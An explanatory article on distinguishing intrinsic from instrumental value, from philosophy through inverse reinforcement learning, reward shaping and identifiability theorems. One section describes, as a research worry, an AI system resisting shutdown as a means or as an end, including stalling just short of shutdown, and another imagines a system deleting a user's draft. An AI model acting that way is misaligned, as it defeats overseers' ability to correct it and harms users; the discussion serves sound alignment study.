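# Telling intrinsic from instrumental value in an agent's behaviour

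## Ends, means and what an observer wants to know

Something has intrinsic value for an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) if the agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value if the agent wants it only because it expects the thing to lead to something else. Intrinsic value is also called "terminal" or "final" value. The two motives often produce the same behaviour, so an observer who sees only what the agent does may be unable to tell which motive the agent has.

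In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) illustrate the difficulty with a choice of food. Alice has an AI assistant that learns her likes and dislikes by watching what she chooses, and she chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case eating them is an end in itself. Or she may want to stay healthy and believe that vegetables are better for her, in which case eating them is a means, and she may even dislike the taste. Her choice is the same in both cases, but the assistant should respond differently. If she loves ice cream and eats vegetables only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, it should cook them more often. An assistant that guesses wrong may keep serving her food she dislikes or look for desserts she doesn't want.

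### What an agent wants and what is good

In this sense, intrinsic value is a fact about Alice. Moral philosophers also use the phrase for the goodness a thing has in itself, whether or not anybody wants it. People easily confuse the two, partly because the same kind of questioning leads to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people in need. Helping them is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it pleases them. At some point, the only answer left to why something is good is that it just is. Alice could explain her dinner with a similar series of reasons, but the last would be something she wants, which may or may not be good.

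Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued for separating the distinction between ends and means from the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, restates the point as a difference between the ways people value things and the ways things have value. Her examples show how much these can differ. Money is good for what it buys, yet the miser values it for its own sake. A child does the same with a tattered teddy bear that has no value at all. Penicillin could cure infections for millennia before anyone knew it, so it had instrumental value that nobody recognised. An observer who wants to know what drives the miser doesn't have to decide whether he is right to value money for its own sake.

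Authors use different terms. Korsgaard uses "intrinsic" only for goodness and "final" for how people value things, while Langton speaks of a person valuing something intrinsically. Marklund and colleagues use the term "terminal goals".

### Mixed motives, and parts of an end

The same thing can have both intrinsic and instrumental value for an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) counts a desire as intrinsic if the person wants the thing at least partly for its own sake. Its example is a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would otherwise lose sleep worrying. When people call a desire instrumental, they usually mean that it is merely instrumental. If Alice likes vegetables a little and cares about her health a great deal, both explain her dinner, and the assistant needs to know how much she would still want the vegetables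 if they did nothing for her health.

Parts of an end are also hard to classify, because an agent can value them for the sake of the end even though they don't cause it. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, notes that a person can value a cup of sugar for the sake of a cake, though the sugar becomes part of the cake rather than causing it as an oven does. The encyclopedia's entry on desire has a similar category for actions, the "realizer" desire. Someone who wants to be civil and tolerant may want to hold back from yelling at a drunk under the window, where holding back is itself the civil act rather than a means to civility later. Langton adds a case in which the valued object is neither a cause nor a part. Rudolph values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage, and would do so whatever effects it had.

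An observer can test whether Alice values vegetables only as a cause of health by giving her a pill that protects her health equally well and watching whether she still eats vegetables. This kind of test is of little use when the means is part of the end, because the end cannot be supplied without it. For example, nobody can be civil all evening without a single civil act. An observer who relies on such tests will therefore tend to mistake a part of a larger end for a separate end.

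### A student who studies every night

Alice makes a single choice, but repeated behaviour may also come from habit. A student who studies every night may enjoy studying, or she may want to pass an exam and expect studying to help her do so. She may also study from habit, opening her books when dinner ends without thinking about what she will gain. A habit, in this sense, is an act that a familiar cue triggers regardless of the current value of its outcome. Someone watching from across the street could not tell these three cases apart.

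Enjoying the work and wanting to pass differ in what they rest on. Instrumental wanting depends on a belief that the means leads to the end, and intrinsic wanting does not. The encyclopedia's entry on desire describes how the dependence arises. A person already wants some result, she concludes that a certain step would make it likelier, and she comes to want the step. If she is rational, she wants it more strongly the more she wants the result and the more useful the step seems. Suppose now that the college cancels the exam, or announces that everyone who turns up will pass. The student who studied only to pass has lost her reason to open the books. The student who enjoys them has the same reason as yesterday. (The student with the habit may well sit down at her desk too, so an observer cannot read enjoyment straight off the fact that someone carries on.)

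Tenen describes a case in which this mark gives the wrong answer. A cyclist values her bike because it wins races, but she may also admire it for its own sake because its design makes it so fast. If she became convinced that the bike was slow, she would stop admiring it, although her admiration was never a wish to win. Similarly, the student could delight in a set of practice papers because they are such efficient preparation, and find them boring once there is nothing to prepare for. Losing a belief about a thing's usefulness can therefore remove a reason for enjoying it as well as a purpose for it. Tenen proposes looking at why the person responds as she does. On this view, she values a thing for the sake of something else when she is prone to want it to contribute to that other thing and takes this desire as a reason for acting. The proposal handles the cyclist's case, but it depends on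 her reasons, which an observer cannot see directly. The belief mark is cruder but easier to apply, and it gives the right answer in ordinary cases.

Believing that a means would work is also not enough to value it as a means. Tenen describes another student, who judges that an evening in the library would be best for the exam but has no desire to go and plans to attend a birthday party instead. Even if the party were cancelled, she would not go to the library. Tenen denies that this student values the library as a means, but grants that philosophers may dispute this. The case shows why an observer should not infer what a person is moved to do from what she thinks would be useful.

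### Reward and value in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents can learn to act from numerical rewards, has a formal version of the same distinction. It describes the world as a set of states and lets the agent move between them by taking actions, sometimes with random results. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The student's policy therefore includes what she would do on the evening after the exam or when she has a fever, as well as on the ordinary evenings when anyone is likely to see her.

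A reward function assigns each state or act a number for how much it counts in itself, so it represents intrinsic value. A value function assigns each state the total reward the agent can expect from there onward. The name "value function" can be confusing, because a state with no intrinsic value can still score high if good things tend to follow it.

Marklund and colleagues build a world of three states in which the gap is wide. The agent spends most of its time in a waiting state, with a reward of 0. From there it can try to reach a state that serves as the means, where the reward is −1. The next step takes it to the end, which pays a large reward and drops it back into waiting. Suppose that the end pays 20 and that an attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds one time in a hundred. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 a step. Since this world never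 stops, a plain total would grow without limit, so the value function counts only reward above or below that long-run average. With the waiting state set at zero, the numbers are these:

| State | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 18.6 |
| End | 20 | 19.8 |

In the value column, the means looks almost as good as the end. Only the reward column shows that the means is something the agent puts up with to reach the end. In formal terms, an end has reward of its own, while a pure means has value without it. An agent that plans well will head for the means even though being there is unpleasant, as Alice may eat vegetables she dislikes. Its choices track value, so the observer has to infer reward from them. Similarly, an evening at the desk has high value for the student whether the reward lies in the studying, because she enjoys it, or in the result, because she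 wants to pass.

The planner is whatever turns an agent's reward function into its policy. An ideal planner always picks the action with the highest expected total reward. A human planner includes fatigue, misjudged odds and habits. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed actions, which requires an assumption about the planner because different rewards can lead to the same actions. For example, the same week of studying can come from a student who loves the work and plans well, or from one who would rather be elsewhere but wrongly believes the exam is still to come.

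### What depends on the answer

Help that mistakes a means for an end can be worse than no help. Suppose a helper in the three-state world has a reward function with a single error, which credits the means with +1 instead of −1. Going round the circuit now appears to yield 21 in 102 steps, about 0.21 a step, while staying at the means appears to yield 1 at every step. The helper therefore stays, and the person it works for gets −1 at every step, the worst average this world allows. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, in their example, mixing any fixed share of the value function into the reward function, however small, has the same effect once the reward at the end is large enough and the waits are long enough.

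They name two conditions behind the failure: the agent cannot return to the end often, and it can linger at a means that yields much less reward than average. They expect the failure to occur beyond their example, but they leave a theorem for richer environments to future work. The same error may do little harm where the agent cannot linger at a means. A student can linger at studying, so a tutor who mistakes it for the goal of a student who only wants to pass will arrange more and more of it, and has no particular reason to get her to the exam.

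A forecaster who knows the student's routine can predict what she will do tomorrow night without knowing her motives, as long as nothing changes. Her motives begin to matter when her circumstances change. If a friend offers her notes that cut the work to an hour, a student who wants only to pass will probably take them and go out, while one who enjoys studying has less reason to accept.

Someone judging whether an AI system is safe needs to know whether behaviour such as resisting shutdown is a means or an end. Marklund and colleagues summarise the long-standing worry that a system will resist shutdown as a means, because it can achieve very little when it is off and so staying on serves almost any goal. If that is the whole explanation, resistance should fade when staying on is no longer useful, for instance when another system will finish the task. If staying on has become an end, the system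 should resist even then.

Marklund and colleagues suggest one way something like this could happen. Suppose people want a system to shut down, and its reward function, through the error described above, also rewards steps towards shutting down. The system can then collect the most reward by repeating those steps and never taking the last one. They describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. The label fits loosely, because the system is rewarded for the steps, and staying on is a means to taking more of them.

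## What the choices of a perfectly rational agent leave open

Suppose the student plans without mistakes and an observer knows her whole policy. Ng and Russell (2000) studied this case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and found that a large set of reward functions can still fit the same behaviour.

A small version of the student's world, covering one evening and the exam the next day, shows why. She can study, which gives a reward of −1 and leaves her prepared, or idle, which gives 0 and leads to no further choices or rewards. Once prepared, she can sit the exam, which gives 10, or skip it, which gives 0. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), here 0.9, so later rewards count for less. Studying is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and idling is worth 0, so she studies and sits the exam.

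Suppose the observer knows everything except the rewards. Let *c* be the reward of studying and *e* the reward of sitting the exam, with idling and skipping still at 0. Her behaviour is optimal whenever *e* ≥ 0 and *c* + 0.9*e* ≥ 0. The true pair, −1 and 10, meets both conditions. So do 8 and 1, which describe a student who loves the work and hardly cares about the exam, and 0 and 0, which describe a student who cares about nothing and for whom studying is as good as idling. Watching more evenings of the same kind adds no new condition.

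Ng and Russell's general result has the same form. For a world with finitely many states and rewards attached to states, the observed policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R is the list of rewards, P_π gives the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, P_a gives the same probabilities if the agent always takes action *a*, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of every state for an agent that follows π. The bracket in front compares where the observed action leads with where *a* would lead, so the formula requires the observed action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. These conditions are linear in R, so if two reward functions meet them, any mixture of the two does too. If an observer can rule out neither love of the work nor the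 wish to pass, every blend of the two also remains possible.

To pick one reward function from the set, Ng and Russell suggest choosing the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the standard version also penalises large rewards, which favours functions with few rewarding states. This produces a single answer, but the penalty amounts to an assumption that agents have few ends, and nothing in the student's evenings supports that assumption.

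### Moving reward from the end to the means

There is an exact recipe for producing some of the rival reward functions. It comes from work on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help a learner along. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their answer starts with a potential, a function Φ (phi) that assigns any number to each state, with zero for states where the story ends. For every move from a state s to a state s′, one then adds

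γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves.

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second move comes one step later, so its addition counts γ times as much and contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The same happens at every later step, and in the end only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount depends only on where the agent starts. Every plan from a given state therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best plan stays the best.

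For the student, set the potential at 10 for being prepared and at 0 everywhere else:

| Act | Old reward | Addition | New reward | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | −1 | +9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sit the exam | 10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Skip the exam | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

The totals include the discounted reward of what follows. Call the student with the old rewards reluctant and the one with the new rewards keen. The reluctant student puts up with studying for the sake of the exam. For the keen student, studying is worth 8 in itself and the exam is worth nothing. For both students, studying beats idling by 8 and sitting the exam beats skipping it by 10. The recipe also makes skipping the exam bad in itself for the keen student, because someone who loved studying but was indifferent to exams would have no reason to sit one.

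The potential in this example is the value that being prepared had for the reluctant student, so the recipe has turned instrumental value into reward. Doing this caused serious problems in the three-state world described earlier, because the agent could collect the extra reward again and again by staying at the means. Under shaping, staying in a state with potential 10 instead adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 at every step. Ng and colleagues trace well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that lack this form. For instance, if the student received 9 each time she became prepared and lost nothing when she forgot the material, she could do well by repeatedly forgetting and relearning it.

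According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already found this kind of transformation in 1975. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the rewards other than this recipe or multiplying them all by a positive number may make the agent's policy worse in some environment. When the environment is a single, known one, more rival reward functions fit the agent's choices than the recipe produces. The pair 8 and 1 from the start of this section is one of these extra rivals, since no potential turns the true rewards into it.

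Watching the student learn may not help either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but has the potential added to its initial estimates of how good each action is. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad category of policies they behave identically. A student who enjoys becoming prepared could therefore go through the same trial and error as one who only began the term with a high estimate of how useful preparation would be.

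### When a changed world tells the students apart

Suppose the college changes the syllabus, and the student knows that her books no longer cover it. Studying still takes up her evening but prepares her no better than idling would. The reluctant student now compares −1 for studying with 0 for idling, and stops studying.

The keen student's choice depends on where her 8 came from. If it belongs to the act of studying, she compares 8 with 0 and carries on. But the recipe attached the bonus of 9 to the transition into being prepared, which she no longer makes. Without the bonus, studying gives her −1, so she stops on the same evening as the reluctant student. The cancellation argument holds whatever the chances of moving between states, so no other change to her world would separate these two descriptions either. If an observer offered her a tutor, a harder exam or a second sitting, both descriptions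 would still predict the same choices.

Some of the ambiguity is therefore only a difference in notation. "Wants to pass" and "gains 9 on becoming prepared and loses 10 on leaving that state" describe the same choices. Loving the act of studying is a different end, but the difference didn't show in the original world because studying and becoming prepared always happened together. Both readings of the keen student produce the same table above, so an observer has to check what each number is attached to before deciding whether two reward functions differ in substance.

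Someone might object that the student either enjoys becoming prepared or doesn't, even if this never affects her choices. If intrinsic value includes what she feels, the objection is right, and the observer would need evidence other than her choices. But the answer doesn't matter to a forecaster, or to a helper who wants to know which plan is best for her from where she now stands, because both descriptions rank the plans in the same order.

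The argument also assumes that the discount factor stays the same. Suppose the student became so impatient that γ fell to 0.05. Studying would then be worth −1 + 0.05 × 10 = −0.5 to the reluctant student, and she would idle. A student whose bonuses had been fixed at the old factor would still get 8 for studying and would carry on. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for agents whose choices contain some randomness, observing them under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments resolves the ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) points out that this proof also assumes that the reward for a move depends on the state and the act but not on where the move leads. This assumption excludes a bonus for the transition itself, so a change of environment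 can reveal more about the agents in that proof than about the student.

### Watching the agent in many environments

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity in a similar way, for rewards that attach only to states. They use the term "representational unidentifiability" for differences that no environment could reveal. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the unit and the zero point have changed. (Adding a constant doesn't affect the choices because their worlds never end. If an agent could end an episode, a bonus at every step would give it a reason to keep going.) The term also covers a reward that is the same in every state. An agent with such a reward may do anything, so no behaviour can rule that reward out.

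They call ambiguity "experimental unidentifiability" when it remains because the observer has not yet seen the right environment. Their example is an agent that always takes a shortest path through a maze to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps a square *y* gives a smaller reward as well and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls can show that *y* is rewarding. In another maze, the agent prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4, which gives the observer some idea of how the two rewards compare.

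If the observer can build any environment on a fixed set of states, Amin and Singh prove that a small number of experiments removes all the experimental unidentifiability, to any chosen accuracy. The observer first pairs the states and lets the agent stay where it is or switch to the partner state. Each choice shows which state of the pair is at least as rewarding as the other, so one experiment halves the candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst. For each remaining state, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying there for certain and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent, and those odds place the state on a scale from 0 to 1.

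The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. With 100 states and a permitted error of one hundredth, about 21 experiments are enough: 7 to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 7 to adjust the odds. But for each experiment, the observer has to rebuild the world completely and then learn what the agent would do from every state. Amin and Singh themselves call such control unrealistic.

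They therefore also study an observer who can only choose from a restricted set of environments. Their algorithm picks the environment that is expected to rule out the most remaining reward functions, observes the agent there and repeats. They tested it on 10-by-10 mazes with a reward of 10 on one square, 1 on five squares and 0 on the rest. The observer could build walls but couldn't, for example, let the agent jump from one corner to another. They also tried inferring the rewards from a single maze. Even with the best combination of maze and selection rule, the estimate for some square was off by more than 5 on average, over half the largest reward, although the observer knew the agent's full policy in that maze.

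A cooperative agent can act to reveal its ends, but its behaviour in a single task still leaves the reward unidentifiable. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this point about an earlier proposal in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and the person can actively reduce the machine's uncertainty about the reward. They suggest combining the proposal with observations from several tasks.

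### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds from one environment. They let the reward for a move depend on the state, the act and the result, which allows another kind of rival reward function besides those produced by shaping. When an act has several possible results, a rival can give more reward for one and less for another, as long as the average stays the same.

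If an evening of studying prepares a student four times in five, and a failed evening leads to nothing further, two students can behave alike but have different rewards. The first gets −1 from studying whether or not it works. The second gets 1 when it works and −9 when it fails, which also averages −1. If a worse textbook reduces the chance of success to two in five, the first student still studies, because her total is −1 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 2.6. The second student's average reward from studying falls to −5 and her total to −1.4, so she idles.

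The table below gives the main results of Skalse and colleagues. "Course" means a whole sequence of events from a starting state onward, and "fragment" means any finite part of one. The table omits rewards for impossible moves and for moves the agent can never reach from a starting state, which are undetermined in most cases.

| Unlimited data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Every optimal act in every state | Any change that keeps the same acts optimal |
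| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent | Shaping; moving reward between the results of an act |
| The total reward of each course | Shaping with potential 0 at every start |
| Noisy comparisons of courses | Shaping with equal potential at every start |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, and more in some environments |
| Choices between lotteries over courses | The scale; shaping with equal potential at every start |

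A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses better acts more often but makes random errors, which become rarer as the difference in worth between the acts grows. These errors make it reveal more than an agent that makes none. A flawless student studies for an exam regardless of whether it is worth 2 or 200. A Boltzmann-rational student sometimes idles by mistake, but less often when the exam is worth 200, so the frequency of her mistakes shows how much is at stake. This works only if the observer already knows how her error rate depends on the stakes. The noise in the comparisons follows the same rule, and Skalse and colleagues stress that the results for comparisons rely heavily on the exact form of that noise.

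Comparisons of fragments can even distinguish the reluctant student from the keen one, although both make the same choices. Taken alone, an evening of study gives the reluctant student −1 and the exam gives her 10, while the keen student gets 8 and 0. If asked, the reluctant student would say she prefers the exam, and the keen student would say the evening of study. The difference in potential cancels out only over the whole course of events, and a fragment can end before that happens. The result assumes that people judge a fragment only by the reward inside it, not by what it leads to.

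How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and colleagues find that most of these kinds of data are enough if the goal is only an optimal policy for the same environment. Error-free comparisons of fragments are not enough in some environments. They give only the order of the rewards, and an agent facing uncertain outcomes also needs to know the rewards' relative sizes.

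Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an act's chances of leading to each result have changed in a new environment, a reward function can fit the old behaviour perfectly and still give the act any average reward in the new one. In the textbook example, rewards of −4 for an evening of studying that works and 11 for one that fails also average −1 when studying succeeds four times in five. When it succeeds two times in five, they average 5. A student with these rewards likes studying best when it fails, and her behaviour on the old evenings cannot rule them out. The proof depends on letting the reward vary with the result, so an observer who has good reason to think that the student's rewards attach only to states and acts can rule them out.

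Combining different kinds of data helps when one kind resolves an ambiguity that another leaves. But Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds leave similar ambiguities when the environment stays the same, so they suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

### What it would take in practice

To apply these results to a real student, an observer needs to see her in different environments. Ten terms in which studying leads to passing are the same environment observed ten times. A new environment has to separate things that have so far gone together. If the student might want to pass, enjoy the subject or value her parents' praise, a term without an exam separates the subject from passing. But if her parents praise only good results, a term without an exam also removes the praise. The observer then needs another situation to separate passing from praise, for example a term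 in which her parents never learn her marks.

The strongest theorems also assume that the observer knows what the agent would choose in every state of each environment, but an onlooker sees only the states the agent visits. If the student always prepares, no one learns what she would do on the morning of an exam she hadn't prepared for. Amin and Singh also consider this more limited kind of observation, which generally leaves more reward functions possible. To learn the missing choices, the observer has to wait for unusual situations or create them in an experiment.

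Even then, her ends have to stay the same across environments. A student watched over several years may come to enjoy a subject she took up only for the exam, and combining her early and late choices would then mix two reward functions. She also has to know how each new environment works. If nobody has told her about the new syllabus, she will go on studying whether or not she enjoys it.

Skalse considers it unrealistic to remove all ambiguity outside very narrow domains. He adds that the remaining ambiguity matters little to someone who only wants to imitate an agent, but a great deal to someone who wants to know its motives. Even someone who wants to know the motives may not need the whole reward function. In principle, observing the student on one evening when she knows that studying can't help her pass is enough to show whether she studies only to pass, provided that she plans perfectly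 and doesn't act from habit.

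## What choices leave open when the agent may plan badly

Real students misjudge how long a chapter will take, put off work they care about and forget what they meant to revise. An observer who allows for such failings has to infer from the same behaviour both what a student wants and how her wants lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the two cannot be told apart from behaviour alone.

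Armstrong and Mindermann write the planner as a function p that turns a reward function R into a policy π, so p(R) = π. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if together they produce it. They assume that the observer already knows the environment and the agent's complete policy. Such an observer can predict what the student will do in every situation and only has to work out why.

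### Any reward function fits any behaviour

For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns the reward function into the policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. Such a planner would make the student study every night whatever she wants, so her studying is compatible with wanting to pass, wanting to fail, or wanting only a tidy desk.

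Armstrong and Mindermann then build three compatible pairs directly from the policy. They call these pairs degenerate because nobody would accept them as an account of a person.

| Planner | Reward function | The student on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns her actual policy for any reward function | 0 for everything | Wants nothing, and studies anyway |
| Greedy: takes the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each act she takes, 0 for any other | Wants to study when she studies and to sit the exam when she sits it |
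| Anti-greedy: takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each act she takes, 0 for any other | Hates everything she does, and does it for that reason |

The greedy pair matters most for telling means from ends. A greedy planner never looks ahead, so it never chooses an act as a step towards something else. If the reward function also gives 1 for whatever the student does, every act is an end in itself. Cancelling the exam doesn't refute this reading if she goes out that evening instead, because her policy also covers evenings when no exam is due, and the reward function already gives 1 for going out on them. The pair produces exactly the behaviour of someone who studies only to pass, but it contains no instrumental value.

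Another rival reverses what the student wants. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define a negative planner, −p, which treats a reward function R as p would treat −R. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged. The student in the earlier example gets −1 for studying and 10 for sitting the exam, with a discount factor of 0.9. Her negative gets 1 for studying and −10 for sitting the exam, and always picks the plan with the lowest total. Studying totals 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, which is lower than the 0 for idling, so she studies too. She then sits the exam, because −10 is lower than the 0 for skipping it. The same behaviour therefore fits a student who wants to sit the exam and plans well, and one who wants to avoid it but always picks the worst plan.

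### Why more environments do not help

When the observer knows that the agent plans perfectly, seeing her act in different environments removes much of the ambiguity. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that if the effects of actions differ enough between environments, the inferred reward function will transfer to new environments, even if the observer cannot identify it fully.

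No such experiment can separate the student from her negative. Suppose the college cancels the exam. The original student compares −1 for studying with 0 for idling and idles. Her negative compares 1 with 0, picks the lower number and also idles. The two agree in every other environment for the same reason. The degenerate pairs also still fit, because an observer can treat all the environments as one large environment and rebuild the pairs from the agent's policy there. A model can therefore predict an agent correctly in many changed situations and still be wrong about her values. For example, it might represent a smoker as valuing smoking when she would keep smoking in all those situations without valuing it.

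### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this preference helps here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question.

Any program that produces a compatible pair can also produce the policy with one more short instruction, which runs the planner on the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code are also enough to turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, for example by assigning 1 to whatever the policy does, so these pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. The negated pair needs little more than two extra minus signs, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what an agent wants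 from the opposite.

The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the true account of the student, which would make that account the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by assuming a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take little code.

They also argue that any sensible account of a person is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to state how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this as a conjecture, and their negative result does not depend on it. Even if the sensible pair were among the simplest, the degenerate pairs would be nearly as simple, so we could not identify the sensible pair by its simplicity. If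 the conjecture is true, preferring simpler pairs would lead us to the wrong answer.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still explain the student's weekdays with the indifferent planner and her weekends with the greedy one.

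### What this means for someone who wants to help

Suppose a helper has to act for the student without knowing her reward function. The helper's regret is the difference between the total reward of the best policy and the total reward of the policy the helper follows. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, who studied agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. For any policy π and state s,

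max_R Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)(s).

Whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. For example, there may be two options for one evening, each worth between −1 and 1 to the student. The worst regret possible is 2, when the helper picks an option worth −1 and the other is worth 1. A helper who always picks the same option risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin limits the average regret to 1, and no other rule has a better worst case.

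The bound covers reward functions that nobody would attribute to a student, so it doesn't predict how badly a sensible helper will do. But any better guarantee requires excluding some of those functions, and behaviour can't rule them out without an assumption about the planner.

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed a closely related problem that he called the "easy goal inference problem". The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. The problem is "easy" because it removes every practical obstacle, but Christiano considers it far from solved.

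Christiano explains that better prediction doesn't solve the problem, because a perfect model of the student reproduces her mistakes along with everything else. To help her do better than she would alone, a helper has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and it can't learn that just by predicting her more accurately. Simple assumptions about errors work in narrow tasks where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another. Christiano doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

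He also suspects that progress in cognitive science may show that the question is not well defined. There might then be no fact about whether a student who always starts late is making a mistake or prefers to work that way. This is plausible for some work habits but hard to believe in every case, since a student who misses an exam because she misread the date has clearly made a mistake.

### A procrastinator who seems not to care

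Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assuming a planner, usually a Boltzmann-rational one. A simulation of procrastination shows how this assumption can go wrong. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can wait, which leaves her utility unchanged, or work, which lowers it by 1 and later brings a reward. The reward shrinks very slightly with each day of delay, and after the ninth day she can no longer earn it. The observer knows all this except how large the reward is for her.

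A rational agent does the task on the first day if it is worth doing, because waiting only reduces the reward, and otherwise never does it. Alice waits until the ninth day. If an observer assumes that her choices are near-optimal with some random error, then after six days of waiting the observer is very confident that the reward isn't worth the work to her. When she does the task, the best explanation within this model is that she acts largely at random, and the estimate of the reward returns to roughly its starting value.

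A second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give much more weight to what happens now than to what happens soon. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives a standard example. People typically prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but after 30 days they sometimes take the 100 dollars at once rather than wait another day for the 110.

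A small calculation shows how this leads to procrastination. Suppose the effort of working is worth −1, the reward is worth 4 and arrives two days after the work, and a delay of d days divides the worth of anything by 1 + d. Working today is worth −1 + 4/3, or about 0.33. Working tomorrow seems better, at −1/2 + 4/4 = 0.5, because the effort is no longer immediate. If Alice doesn't foresee that she will reason the same way tomorrow, she puts the task off each morning, even though she cares about it the whole time. On the last day, her only alternative is never doing it, which is worth 0, so she works.

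In the simulation, the observer who uses the second model never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care. This model does better because it includes Alice's bias. The comparison doesn't show what happens when an observer's model includes the wrong bias.

### Building in known biases

Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, who used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences together with particular planning biases, such as hyperbolic discounting and short-sighted planning. This method avoids the problem the theorem raises by considering only a few kinds of planner, which excludes the indifferent and negated planners.

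An agent with a known bias can even reveal more about her ends than a perfectly rational agent would. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she prefers. An over-optimistic agent risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about her optimism learns which one she wants.

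An observer who assumes the wrong bias, however, can mistake a means for an end. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She has underestimated the time needed, a common error known as the planning fallacy. An observer who instead attributes her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting may conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. A system that believed this might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

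### How accurate the model has to be

No one expects a model of a person to be exactly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines which errors in the model still lead to a reward function with the right optimal policies. A model that assumes perfect choice guarantees this only if it is exactly right. A Boltzmann-rational model gives the right optimal policies for any agent who takes every act at least occasionally and takes the best acts most often, whatever the exact pattern of her errors. Alice is not such an agent, because on eight of the nine days she is most likely to wait when she would do better to work.

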